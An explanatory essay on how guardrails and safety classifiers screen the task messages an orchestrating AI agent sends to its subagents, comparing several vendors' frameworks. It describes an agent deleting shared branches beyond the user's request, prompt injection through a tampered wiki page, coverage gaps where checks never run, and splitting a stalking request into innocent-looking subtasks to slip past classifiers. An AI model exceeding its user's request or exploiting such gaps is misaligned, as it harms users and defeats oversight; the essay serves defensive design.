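# Screening the messages an orchestrating AI agent sends to its subagents

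## How one AI agent delegates work to another

An AI agent is a language model running in a program that lets it take actions, such as searching files, running commands and calling other software, step by step until a job is done. In many agents, an orchestrator, the model that converses with the user, gives parts of the work to subagents, which are model instances that each work on one delegated task in their own context. The orchestrator assigns each task by writing a delegation message to the subagent. Screening that message means checking it automatically, ideally before the subagent acts. A guardrail is any automatic check that can stop, change or flag a message or an action. One familiar kind is the safety classifier, a model that labels text as allowed or disallowed under a content policy. It usually checks what the user types, but the orchestrator writes the delegation message inside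 the system after that check has run.

This kind of delegation is now common. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, noted in March that coding agents widely support it. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI added it in beta to the Responses API (the interface through which other people's programs call OpenAI's models) on 9 July 2026. ChatGPT's "ultra" setting uses the same mechanism, according to OpenAI's guide for builders.

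### A model call, its context and its tools

In each call to a language model, a program sends the model text, called its context, and the model writes text back. The model can use only this context and what it learned in training, so it cannot take an earlier remark by the user into account if the remark is missing from the context.

The context is divided into labelled messages. A system message holds standing instructions for the whole conversation, a developer message holds instructions from whoever built the application, and a user message holds what the person typed. Some interfaces combine the first two. Companies train their models to weigh an instruction partly by its label, so the label can matter as much as the wording.

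To delete a file, a model must write a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, the values the tool needs. The surrounding program reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context. OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, describes this process as a loop that starts when the program calls the model. If the model produces a final answer, the loop ends. If it produces tool calls, the program runs them, appends the results and calls the model again, up to a maximum number of turns.

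Some tool arguments allow only a few values. For example, the `get_proposal` tool in the sample code of OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide takes a single argument, which must be "alpha" or "beta", and ordinary software can reject anything else. Other arguments are free text, such as the body of an e-mail or a command for the computer to run. The task for a subagent is also free text, and no list of permitted values can separate good tasks from bad ones.

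### Why work moves to a second context, and who words the task

An agent delegates mainly to keep its own context uncluttered. Every file it reads stays in that context and adds to the cost of later calls. A subagent reads the files in a separate context and returns only the result. Anthropic's guide for users of its coding agent, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, compares subagents to browser tabs, which let someone follow a side question without losing the main thread. Subagents can also work at the same time. OpenAI advises against delegating when each step depends on the one before, or when agents would compete to change the same thing.

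Products differ in who decides to delegate. At most settings, OpenAI's coding agent Codex delegates only when directly asked, but at the Ultra level it can delegate unasked, according to OpenAI's documentation. Claude Code delegates on its own when a task fits the description of an available subagent. A user can also pick a subagent by name, but Anthropic notes that the user's message still goes to the main model, which uses it to write a separate instruction for the subagent.

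### One delegation, step by step

In an invented example, a programmer who shares code with colleagues types "clean up old branches" to an orchestrator. Branches are parallel lines of work that people open for new features and often forget to remove. Local branches exist only on the programmer's own computer, while remote branches sit on a server that the whole team uses, and some of those hold colleagues' unfinished work. The orchestrator finds many remote branches with similar names and tells a subagent to delete every remote branch that matches a pattern.

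The subagent in this case is invented, but the rest closely follows an incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log. A user asked for the same cleanup, and the agent tried to delete the remote branches. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's account, adds that Claude Code's safeguard blocked the batch deletion because the wording was vague and the user may have meant only local branches.

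In OpenAI's hosted interface the delegation begins with a setting. The developer switches on multi-agent mode in the request, and OpenAI's servers then add a developer message to the orchestrator's context, which the developer can supplement but cannot edit or remove. This message tells the model that it is `/root`, the primary agent of a team, that it may start subagents, and that all agents in the team are equally capable and have the same tools. It also explains how to address them. To start one, the orchestrator writes a call to `spawn_agent`. The sample call that OpenAI prints has three fields:

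| Field | What it holds | Value in the branch example |
|---|---|---|
| `task_name` | A short label for the subagent | branch_cleanup |
| `fork_turns` | How much of the conversation so far the subagent receives | none |
| `message` | The delegation message, in free text | Delete every remote branch whose name starts with "feature/". |

OpenAI's servers, not the developer's program, carry out this call and return the subagent's full address, here `/root/branch_cleanup`. The program receives a record of the call with the `message` field encrypted. A completed call means only that the subagent exists. OpenAI says that in its Agents API, a second hosted interface with its own version of delegation, a finished "create" action likewise does not show that the subagent has finished its task.

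Next the servers assemble the subagent's context. It contains a developer message much like the orchestrator's, any earlier conversation that `fork_turns` allows, and the delegation message under the heading NEW_TASK, with the names of sender and recipient. The subagent therefore receives the text of the orchestrator's tool argument as an instruction.

The `fork_turns` setting controls how much of the conversation the subagent receives. OpenAI's sample call uses "all", which passes the conversation on. The blogger luna-shi found in the Codex source code that the options are none, all, or the last few turns. With "none", the subagent in the example gets a clear, specific order about remote branches but never sees the words "clean up old branches", so it can't tell that the user never mentioned remote branches. With "all", it could in principle notice this, though nothing requires it to check.

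In Claude Code, by contrast, an ordinary subagent starts without the conversation history by default. According to Anthropic, its context contains its own system prompt, the delegation message, the project's standing instruction files, a snapshot of the code repository's state, and a few smaller items. Some built-in subagents start without the instruction files too. A fork, unlike an ordinary subagent, inherits the whole conversation.

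The subagent now works through the same loop of model calls and tool calls. It might list the remote branches, then write a command that deletes the ones that match. If the tool belongs to the developer, the developer's program has to run the call and send back the result. Each call carries the name of the agent that wrote it, so the program can tell the orchestrator's calls from the subagent's. The program can therefore stop the deletion, but the orchestrator's instruction to delete has already reached the subagent on OpenAI's side, without passing through the program.

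When the subagent finishes, its closing text, called the return message, goes straight to the agent that started it, under the heading FINAL_ANSWER. In the example, it might read "Deleted 41 remote branches." The orchestrator adds the message to its own context and tells the user that the old branches are gone.

Three of the interface's six actions carry text between agents: `spawn_agent` gives a new subagent its first task, `followup_task` gives an existing subagent more work, and `send_message` leaves it a note without starting a new turn. A check that reads only the first task would miss a later change of plan. Subagents can also start subagents of their own. OpenAI's Responses API limits how many can be active at once (three by default, besides the orchestrator), but sets no fixed limit on the number of levels or the total number of agents. Claude Code allows three levels below the main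 conversation unless the user changes the setting. By the third level, two subagents have each paraphrased the orchestrator's interpretation of the user's request.

### Reporting back and handing over

A handoff looks similar, but the second agent takes over the conversation. In the loop that OpenAI describes for its Agents SDK, a handoff replaces the current agent with another, updates the input and runs the loop again. The run ends when the second agent produces a final answer. For example, a general customer-service agent might hand a customer to a refund agent, which then talks to the customer directly.

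A subagent reports to the orchestrator, which continues the conversation with the user. In the branch example, this means the programmer never hears from the subagent and sees its instructions only if the product displays them, so the orchestrator's summary is the only account the programmer is sure to get. After a handoff, by contrast, the user talks directly to the agent doing the work and can correct it. The term "handoff" is used loosely, so it doesn't establish which arrangement a product has. Anthropic, for example, writes that Claude "hands off the work" when it means delegation to a subagent that reports back.

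### Where a check could sit

Text changes hands at five points in the example, and a guardrail could read it at any of them.

| Point | Author of the text | Text in the branch example |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The user | "clean up old branches" |
| Delegation | The orchestrator | "Delete every remote branch whose name starts with 'feature/'." |
| The subagent's actions | The subagent | A command that deletes branches on the shared server |
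| Return | The subagent | "Deleted 41 remote branches." |
| Final answer | The orchestrator | "I have cleaned up the old branches." |

A person wrote only the first of these texts, and there is nothing wrong with it. The branches are already gone when the subagent sends its return message, so a check on that message can raise an alarm but cannot prevent the loss. Such a check may still be worth having, because a subagent that has read a hostile web page can carry the page's instructions back in its report. To prevent the loss, a check has to screen either the delegation message or the subagent's actions. The delegation message states the aim in plain language, and blocking it saves the subagent's whole run. The command shows what will happen even when the delegation message is as vague as "tidy up the repository". By default, Claude Code uses a classifier to evaluate each action, as Vorwerck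 reports in *Running auto mode in production* (2026).

Several faults can produce the same bad message. Anthropic distinguishes four sources of dangerous agent behaviour: an overeager agent that does more than the user wanted, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a file or a web page, and the agent follows them. Anthropic says it does not currently see the misaligned case in practice. The branch example could be overeagerness or a mistake, but a guardrail can screen the message without identifying the cause.

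### What a check can ask, and how it errs

Checks also differ in what they test for. A harm check tests whether a message's content is dangerous in itself. Ordinary safety classifiers work this way and flag content such as weapons instructions or abusive material. The order to delete branches would very probably pass, because programmers delete branches every day and the sentence contains nothing that a content policy forbids.

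An authorization check compares the delegation message with the user's request to determine whether the user wanted what the message orders. In the example, the user said "old" but the message has "every", and the user did not mention the shared server. An authorization check can miss a harmful message that a harm check would catch. If a user asks for help with a poison and the orchestrator passes the request on faithfully, the message passes the authorization check because it matches what the user wanted.

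A role check tests whether a message fits the jobs and permissions of its sender and receiver, so it needs a description of each agent's job. Codex, for instance, comes with an agent called `explorer` for reading code and another called `worker` for making changes, according to OpenAI's *Subagents* page. A role check would flag an order to delete branches if it went to `explorer`, but would let the same order through to `worker` even if the user never asked for it.

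Whatever its question, a check makes two sorts of error. It can block or flag a harmless item, and the share of harmless items that it treats this way is its false-positive rate. It can also let a harmful item through, and the share of harmful items that it lets through is its false-negative rate:

- false-positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items
- false-negative rate = harmful items let through ÷ all harmful items

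The false-positive rate is a share of harmless messages, while the false-negative rate is a share of harmful ones, so when harmful messages are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 delegation messages are harmful, and that a check has a false-positive rate of 2 percent and a false-negative rate of 20 percent. It catches 8 of the 10 harmful messages but also flags about 20 of the 990 harmless ones, so about seven in ten alarms are false. A stricter check would catch more harmful messages but interrupt more harmless work.

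Whether a message counts as harmful also depends on what the check tests for. The branch order is harmless under a content policy, so a content check that passes it has made no error, but an authorization check that passes it has produced a false negative. A low error rate on dangerous content is therefore no evidence that a check would have protected the branches.

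## Whether a delegated task counts as a user prompt

A company that screens user prompts has to decide whether a delegation message counts as one. The answer isn't obvious, because the message is both the orchestrator's output and the subagent's instruction. For example, the orchestrator might write "Delete every remote branch whose name starts with 'feature/'" as an argument of a tool call, and the subagent would then receive that sentence unchanged as its task.

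The `delegate_task` tool from Pydantic, a company that makes software for Python programmers, shows how a delegated task can resemble a user prompt. The tool takes two arguments, the name of an agent and a task. The task must be self-contained because the subagent has its own message history. The orchestrator therefore has to include everything the subagent needs and avoid referring to earlier remarks, as a person does when opening a new chat. The better it does this, the more the task reads like a user prompt.

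### What rank the message has

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by their source in a "chain of command". The version of 27 October 2025 has five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one, and within a level, later instructions override earlier ones. Assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text rank below all five and have "No Authority". A model should ignore instructions in this material unless a higher-level instruction gives them authority.

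OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenage users and false premises, and mention no change to the levels or to subagents.

The list of levels has no entry for a message from another agent. In the orchestrator's conversation, the branch order is part of an assistant message and so has no authority. In the subagent's conversation, its authority depends on its role label. OpenAI explains that the application always sets this label, while the model generates the content. An application can therefore give user authority to text that had none by copying it into a user message.

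A delegated task fits poorly both as a user message and as a message with no authority. If it ranks as a user message and the subagent also receives the conversation so far, the orchestrator could override the user's limits. For example, its order to delete remote branches would override the programmer's initial instruction to "leave the shared server alone", because it is the later message at the same level. If the delegation message has no authority, like other assistant text, a subagent that starts without the conversation would have no task it is allowed to follow.

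One answer is to treat the orchestrator's authority as lent. Its order gets its force from the user's request, or from the developer's decision to switch on delegation, and binds the subagent only as far as the user or developer agreed. Permission to delegate therefore does not cover everything the orchestrator orders. The Model Spec does not state this explicitly for delegated tasks, but the reading fits what OpenAI requires of agents that act on their own. Such an agent and its user should share an understanding of what OpenAI calls the scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. An agent that delegates must hold its subagents, and any that they start, to that scope and to every later change in it, including an order to stop. OpenAI also lists starting subagents, along with hacking and deception,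 among the high-risk activities that a model may not undertake without explicit authorization.

On this reading, the branch order isn't a user prompt. It resembles a note from an employee acting for a manager, valid only within the manager's instructions. But the subagent may be unable to tell what those instructions cover. OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a semi-structured form, with fields for allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost, so that the platform can validate and enforce it. The sample call that starts a subagent has no such fields, so the user's limits reach the subagent only if the orchestrator writes them into the free text or passes on the conversation.

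The developer message that OpenAI adds to every subagent deals mainly with format and doesn't settle the rank of a delegated task. OpenAI tells the subagent to expect messages with a type, a task name, a sender and a payload. The types do establish one rule of authority. A subagent can receive a NEW_TASK, but the orchestrator can receive only a MESSAGE or a FINAL_ANSWER, so no subagent can assign it work. OpenAI tells the orchestrator that its team works "to fulfill the user's goals", but tells the subagent that the team works "to complete a task", and the subagent's message never mentions a user. Neither the orchestrator's message nor the subagent's covers the case where a task conflicts with what the user said. OpenAI's examples of what developers might add concern only when to start subagents.

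Even a clear label might not steer the subagent reliably. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Willison, 2026) reports research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which found that models fail to keep differently labelled text apart and seem to go largely by its style. Ordinary software does not have this weakness, because a program that reads the sender's name from a field can apply a different check to each kind of sender, regardless of the message's style.

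In Anthropic's coding agent, the orchestrator's instruction "is the user message" inside the subagent, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, so every delegated task looks fully authorized. Any later check that treats the subagent's user messages as proof of what the user wants would treat the orchestrator's instruction as proof too. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the orchestrator delegates it, while it is still recognizable as the agent's own choice.

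### The case for equal treatment

One argument for screening a delegated task like a prompt is based only on the receiver, a subagent that carries out the task much as it would a user's request. If a company screens prompts because a model might obey a harmful one, it has the same reason to screen tasks. In OpenAI's hosted interface, subagents have the same model and tools as the orchestrator, so a bad task can do as much damage as a bad prompt.

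A subagent can also refuse, since it has the same safety training as any other copy of the model, but it's doubtful how much protection this gives. Google Cloud quotes a warning that small mismatches of intent can spread from agent to agent, each one acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". It recommends that an agent challenge the delegator, or ask a human, when a request is ambiguous enough. OpenAI wants its models to ask before any costly step if the provenance of an instruction is unclear. But the branch order isn't ambiguous, and a subagent that has never received the user's words has no reason to object to it. Text that a model will obey therefore needs an outside check, though not necessarily the one used for user prompts.

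Delegated tasks can also carry material from an untrustworthy source. OpenAI describes a user who asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page. An attacker has added instructions to disable two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask the user.

OpenAI's example has no subagent, but suppose the assistant is an orchestrator that overlooks the problem and delegates a task that reads "Turn off two-factor authentication for the team accounts." In the orchestrator's context, the order appeared in a tool result among ordinary policy text, where the mismatch might have aroused suspicion. In the subagent's context, the order is simply the task. The wiki page is absent, and the paraphrase has removed every trace of where the order came from.

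That is a strong reason to screen delegated tasks, but a prompt classifier might not catch this one. Administrators sometimes have good reasons to turn off two-factor authentication, and the sentence contains nothing that a typical content policy forbids. The problem is that the instruction came from the wiki page, and the text no longer includes that information. A scan of the page before the orchestrator reads it is more likely to catch the instruction, and Anthropic runs such a scan on tool results in Claude Code's auto mode. If the scan misses it, the delegation message is the next place to catch it, and a check there would need the user's request for comparison.

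Supporters of equal treatment can add that dangerous content, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, is equally dangerous whether a person or a model wrote it. The user label has also never guaranteed a human author. OpenAI defines the user role as covering end users' input but also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". It adds that a model in an API application cannot know whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. A classifier that screens user messages therefore already has to handle text that no user typed, and text from an orchestrator would be another example.

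For a harm check, I see no good answer to this argument in principle, only practical ones about how well classifiers work.

 

An authorization check, by contrast, depends on who wrote the message. A programmer who types "Delete every remote branch whose name starts with 'feature/'" has asked for the deletion, even if it is unwise, but an orchestrator that writes the same words in response to "clean up old branches" has gone beyond the request. A classifier that reads only the text cannot approve the first message and block the second, because they are identical.

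### The case against

Opponents of treating delegated tasks as user prompts can cite that example, since the user never wrote the order. When a user types a prompt, a classifier can assume the user wants what it requests and check only whether the content is acceptable. A delegation message shows only what the orchestrator decided, so a system that treats it as a user prompt assumes consent that nobody gave.

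Labeling a delegated task as a user prompt can also have consequences for the user. OpenAI automatically monitors for possible violations of its usage policies and, after human review, may refer cases of imminent and serious physical danger to law enforcement. If an orchestrator words a task badly and the system records it as the user's prompt, the record attributes to the user a request they never made. Accurate records would prevent this without leaving the message unscreened. OpenAI's interface already attaches the responsible agent's name to each call, so a platform could block the task and log it against the orchestrator.

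A second objection is that the system has already screened the request behind the task. When the orchestrator merely repeats the request, a second screening adds little, because the same classifier will probably return the same verdict on the same content. But orchestrators seldom just repeat the request. In the branch example, the orchestrator widened it after the first screening. The task can also include anything the orchestrator reads after that screening, as in the wiki example.

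The objection also conflates two risks that OpenAI distinguishes. The first is harmful instructions, where the assistant causes harm by following a user's or developer's instructions. The second is misaligned goals, where the assistant pursues the wrong objective because it misunderstood the task or a third party misled it. In OpenAI's example of the second risk, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Screening the user's prompt addresses harmful instructions, but it can't address a misunderstanding that hasn't happened yet. The delegation message may be the first place where that misunderstanding appears in writing.

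The most serious objection is that a task's legitimacy often depends on a conversation the classifier does not receive. Suppose a user explains that she runs a company's server and wants to find staff accounts with weak passwords. The orchestrator then tells a subagent to "list every account whose password is easy to guess". On its own, this looks like preparation for a break-in, and a strict classifier might block it. The branch order, by contrast, looks routine on its own, and only the conversation shows that it goes too far. Missing context can therefore cause both false positives and false negatives, and adjusting the classifier's threshold would reduce one only by increasing the other.

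User prompts have this problem too. "Yes, go ahead" means nothing without the previous message, so a classifier that reads prompts one at a time already lacks context it needs. The natural remedy is to give the classifier the conversation along with the task. That answers the objection, but it also undermines part of the case for treating delegated tasks like user prompts, because comparing a task with an earlier request involves two texts and a different question, even if the same underlying model is used.

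The arguments support treating delegated tasks like user prompts when screening for harmful content, but for little else. A platform that already has a content classifier has good reason to run it on delegated tasks, since none of the arguments against equal treatment shows that dangerous content becomes acceptable when an orchestrator writes it. But when an instruction is dangerous only because the user didn't want it, labeling it a user prompt makes screening worse, because the label hides the information the check most needs, which is that the instruction came from the orchestrator rather than the user.

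### Three designs, three answers

Developers have implemented each of the main answers. OpenAI designed the input guardrails in its Agents SDK to screen the user's message. Claude Code's auto mode treats the delegation as an action by the orchestrator, and a classifier must approve it before the subagent can begin. MAS-Guard, a research system, treats messages between agents as a separate type and checks them against the agents' roles.

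OpenAI's hosted interface also has a separate type for such messages, `agent_message`, with fields for the author and the recipient. So far, OpenAI describes no check that uses this type.

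## Which messages current guardrails check

A delegation message can be checked automatically in two places. The developer's own program can run any application-level guardrails the developer has set up, and the model provider can apply its own classifiers to requests that reach its servers. Companies describe application-level guardrails in detail, sometimes down to the source code, but say less about their own classifiers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says explicitly whether its classifiers cover subagents.

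### The guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a guardrail is a function that the developer writes. It might search a text for passwords or ask a small, cheap model for a verdict. If it finds a problem, it can trigger a "tripwire", an error that halts the run. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, where a guardrail runs depends on its kind:

- An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in the chain.
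- An output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final output.
- A tool guardrail runs only on the function tools to which the developer has attached it.

A function tool is one that the developer has written as an ordinary function, such as `cancel_order` in OpenAI's sample code.

In the branch example, input and output guardrails on the orchestrator would read only the user's request and the final answer. Both are harmless, so both checks would pass.

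OpenAI intends input guardrails for user input, so they run only on the first agent. It warns developers not to rely on input and output guardrails alone when one agent manages others, and advises them to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect. A tool guardrail can run before the tool does, whichever agent made the call, and can skip the call or return a message instead of the result. If the developer wrote a function that deletes one branch at a time, a guardrail on it would run before each of the 41 deletions.

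A subagent would more likely delete the branches with a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, and no tool guardrail would run. According to *Guardrails*, the guide to the Python version of the kit, tool guardrails don't cover the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and changing files, or tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search. The shell exclusion matters because a shell can do almost anything the computer's owner can do. For shell commands and file edits, OpenAI instead recommends human approval, which pauses the run until a person, or a policy the developer has written, accepts or rejects the call.

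OpenAI gives stricter advice for authorized cybersecurity work, such as testing a client's network for weaknesses. It says the developer should check the target, arguments, identity and timing of every sensitive call against the written scope of the job. A separate reviewer should see the exact action and only the context it needs, and the system should refuse the action if the reviewer is unavailable. This comes close to an authorization check, but the developer has to build it, and it covers the subagent's actions rather than the message that ordered them.

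### When the agent acts before the check finishes

By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent, so the user doesn't have to wait for the check. However, the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers, according to *Guardrails*, OpenAI's guide for JavaScript programmers. In blocking mode, the guardrail finishes before the agent starts, so a rejected request never reaches the model.

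If a check takes two seconds and the agent needs one second to write its first tool call, then in parallel mode the agent can make that call, and perhaps begin another, before the check finishes. Blocking mode makes every user wait two seconds longer, including the great majority whose requests are fine.

Delegation makes parallel mode riskier. When an orchestrator starts a subagent through a tool call, a parallel check on the user's message can finish after the subagent has received its task. The runner then halts the agent, but the subagent may already have done something that halting can't undo, such as deleting a branch. OpenAI recommends blocking mode when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and its sample code uses blocking mode, although parallel mode is the default. Parallel mode suits OpenAI's standard example, a check that keeps a customer-service agent from doing someone's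 homework, because the worst outcome is a little wasted computation.

Output guardrails offer no such choice, since they always run after the agent has finished.

### Handoffs and agents as tools

The kit supports handoffs and subagents that report back. OpenAI recommends the `as_tool` method for subagents that report back. The choice between handoffs and these subagents determines which guardrails run.

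A handoff from one agent to another continues the existing run, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*, and only the first agent's input guardrails run. If a developer gives a cleanup agent an input guardrail that rejects any order to touch the shared server, that guardrail never runs when another agent hands off to the cleanup agent. Tool guardrails don't check the handoff either, because the kit processes handoffs separately from ordinary tool calls. If the cleanup agent gives the final answer, its output guardrails run, but those of the agent that handed over do not.

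With `as_tool`, the same guardrail does run. This follows from the source code reproduced in OpenAI's *Agents* reference as of February 2026, though OpenAI's guides don't state it outright. The code turns the orchestrator's tool argument into input for the subagent, then starts a new run with the subagent as the starting agent.

According to OpenAI's *Runner* reference, a run executes the first agent's input guardrails. The subagent is the first agent in the new run, so its input guardrails check the delegation message. It also produces that run's final output, so its output guardrails check the return message. If the delegation message is a plain string, the runner treats it as a user message, even though the orchestrator wrote it.

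Under the first-agent rule, a subagent can therefore still have input guardrails, but only those that the developer gives it or the run's settings supply. It does not inherit the guardrails attached to the orchestrator.

A tripwire also has a weaker effect in a nested run. In the outer run, it raises an error that reaches the developer's program, but in a nested run the `as_tool` code by default catches the error and sends a message about it to the orchestrator, which can then carry on. The orchestrator might reword the task and try again, and nothing in this code prevents that. Developers can have the code raise the error instead, which is safer for a check against irreversible harm, though a single false alarm may then end the whole job. The nested guardrail also runs in parallel with the subagent by default, so the subagent may start work on a task that the guardrail is about to reject.

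To stop a task before the subagent exists, the check has to run on the orchestrator's tool call. The `as_tool` method has no option for attaching a tool guardrail directly, but its `needs_approval` option can be a function that receives the call's arguments. A developer could use that function to read each delegation message and hold suspicious ones for a person to review. A developer could also write an ordinary function tool that starts the subagent and attach a tool guardrail to that tool. Either approach would check the branch order separately before a subagent acted on it.

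### Coverage of one job

A hypothetical job shows how much these rules leave out. A user sends one message. The orchestrator calls three subagents as tools and gives each a task. Each subagent makes four tool calls and returns one report, and the orchestrator writes one final answer. That makes 20 items to check (1 + 3 + 12 + 3 + 1), not counting the results of the subagents' tool calls.

| Guardrail in the Agents SDK | What it checks | Items out of 20 |
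|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail on the orchestrator | The user's message | 1 |
| Output guardrail on the orchestrator | The final answer | 1 |
| Tool guardrails on the subagents' function tools | The subagents' tool calls | Up to 12 |
| Input guardrails on all three subagents | The delegation messages | 3 |
| Output guardrails on all three subagents | The return messages | 3 |

A developer who guards only the orchestrator's input and output covers 2 of the 20 items. Adding tool guardrails raises the total to 14 at best, leaving out the 6 messages between agents. If three of each subagent's four calls are shell commands, the tool guardrails cover only 3 calls and the total drops to 5. Guardrails on the subagents cover the 6 messages between agents, so the kit can cover all 20 items if every tool is a function tool.

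The number of items checked is a poor measure of the risk covered. One delegation message can determine all four tool calls that follow from it, and a guardrail may still misclassify an item it checks.

A job handed off through a chain of three specialists, each making four tool calls, has no separate delegation or return messages. It has one user message, three handoffs, 12 tool calls and one final answer, 17 items in all. Guardrails can cover at most 14 of them, because no kind of guardrail runs on handoffs, even if the developer attaches guardrails to every specialist.

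### Other frameworks

Google's Agent Development Kit lets a developer protect every agent at once with a plugin. A callback is a function that runs at a set point, such as before each model call, and belongs to one agent or tool. A plugin bundles callbacks and applies them to every agent, tool and model call under the same runner, the component that executes the agents, according to Google's *Plugins*. A plugin that checks both model calls and tool calls could therefore read all 20 items. It would also cover any subagent added later, whereas in OpenAI's kit a developer has to add guardrails to each new agent. Google recommends plugins over callbacks for security checks.

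The developer still has to write the check or choose a ready-made one, which may cover less. Google describes its Model Armor plugin as screening user input and model output. A delegation message could count as either, but the description doesn't make this clear. The order of the plugins also matters because, in the Python version, the kit runs plugins that handle the same event in sequence and stops at the first that returns a value. A plugin that removes phone numbers from a model's responses could therefore prevent a safety check listed after it from running on those responses.

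Another of Google's plugins, Tool Call Integrity, signs each stored tool call with a secret key and lets the tool run only if the signature is valid. This can detect a call that someone altered after the model wrote it. The branch order would pass because the orchestrator wrote it.

In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running agents, a guardrail can scan the user's input, tool calls, tool responses and the final output. Microsoft offers the two tool checkpoints only for agents and in preview. If an application starts its subagents through tool calls, a guardrail on the orchestrator could scan both the delegation message and the return message. With all four checkpoints active on every agent, Foundry could also cover all 20 items.

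However, developers have to turn on the tool checkpoints. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail checks for violent content only in user input and final output. This guardrail fully replaces the one on the underlying model, and it does not scan the content of tool calls or tool responses. Microsoft defines user input as the prompt sent to a model or agent, which might include a task from another agent, but it does not address that case. The guardrails also apply only to agents built in Foundry's agent service, so a subagent from elsewhere would need separate protection.

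Defaults differ even within Foundry. An ordinary agent without a guardrail of its own inherits its model's guardrail. A hosted agent, which the developer supplies as a packaged program, runs without a content safety guardrail if the developer leaves out one setting, according to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*. A team that repackages an existing agent as a hosted agent could lose its screening by accident.

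Whether a guardrail checks a message depends on the kind of risk as well as the checkpoint. According to Microsoft, Foundry's prompt-injection detector looks for instructions hidden in documents at the user-input and tool-response checkpoints. It could inspect a tampered wiki page when the orchestrator fetches it, but if it missed the hidden instruction there, it would not check again when the orchestrator passed the instruction on in a tool call.

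Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies, keeps its guardrail checks separate from the models. A program can submit any text to a guardrail, including a delegation message, but must mark it as either input or output, so developers have to decide which a delegated task is. Strands Agents, an open-source kit from Amazon Web Services, has sample code that runs a Bedrock check when an agent receives a new message and again when the agent finishes. A subagent with the same code would probably have its task checked on arrival, but the sample only reports problems, so the developer would have to add code to block messages.

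Pydantic's kit comes closest to checking delegation without extra work. Its guardrails can run on the user's prompt, on each tool call and its result, and on the final output, according to Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*. The orchestrator delegates through an ordinary tool, `delegate_task`, so a guardrail on tool calls should be able to check the task before the subagent starts and the subagent's report when it finishes. The guardrail can block the call, hold it for approval or remove part of the text.

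None of these frameworks has a checkpoint specifically for messages between agents. Neither does ACS, an open standard for safety controls that Microsoft has proposed. Its five checkpoints are input, model, state, tool execution and output. Whether a guardrail checks a delegation message therefore depends on how the application delivers it, and a developer who replaces a tool call with a handoff can change which messages are checked without changing the guardrail.

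### Classifiers on the provider's servers

A provider's classifiers need no setup by the developer. Anthropic runs them on every user request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The classifiers also review everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also describes classifiers that detect harmful output from Fable 5.

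Neither account mentions subagents. The classifiers probably cover them, at least in Claude Code, which Anthropic lists among the products where a flagged request triggers a switch to another model. A Claude Code subagent receives the delegation message as the user message in its context, so the model reads it. But Anthropic has not confirmed this, and "user request" could mean only a request from a person.

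Anthropic also doesn't explain what happens when a classifier flags a subagent's request. In an ordinary conversation, Claude reruns most flagged requests on a less capable model, shows the user a notice and stays on that model. With a subagent, it is unclear whether the orchestrator would switch models too, and whether the user would see the notice.

The switch is off by default in Anthropic's API, which creates a further problem for developers. A blocked request returns a technically successful response, and only the field giving the reason for stopping shows that something went wrong. A program that checks only for errors could therefore treat a blocked subagent as one that had finished its work.

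Even if guardrails had checked every message, they would not have saved the branches. For the Opus models, Anthropic lists four subjects that can trigger a fallback or a block: offensive cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced language models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Classifiers like these check for a few severe dangers, and they already refuse some legitimate requests. However, they can apply the same standard to every application, including one whose developer has added no guardrails.

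OpenAI has published less on this point. It monitors use of its models for policy violations, but its guides to guardrails cover the checks that developers add. They don't establish whether OpenAI's own classifiers examine the user's original message, each subagent's request, or both. OpenAI could screen subagents' requests, since they reach the same servers as any other request, but developers have no documented assurance that it does.

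OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an automatic reviewer for proposed actions, called Auto-review. OpenAI states that applications built with the Responses API or the Agents SDK do not get this reviewer automatically, but it publishes the reviewer's policy as an example for developers who want to build their own. In the hosted multi-agent interface, however, a developer's reviewer could not read the delegation message, because the developer's program receives it encrypted. Any check on the message's wording would therefore have to run on OpenAI's side.

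## Why a safety classifier can miss harm in a delegated task

A safety classifier can screen every delegation message and still catch very little harm. When an orchestrator splits a job, it often leaves the reason for the job out of the messages it sends, and that reason, which remains in the orchestrator's context, may be the only evidence of harm.

### How splitting removes the evidence

A man might ask an orchestrator to find out where his former partner will be on Tuesday evening, and mention that she has blocked his number. A classifier that reads this request has a fair chance of recognizing stalking. If the request gets through, the orchestrator might ask one subagent which running club a certain woman races for, and another when that club trains. Neither task mentions the relationship or the blocked number. People look up running clubs every day, so a classifier that passes both tasks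 has judged each text correctly.

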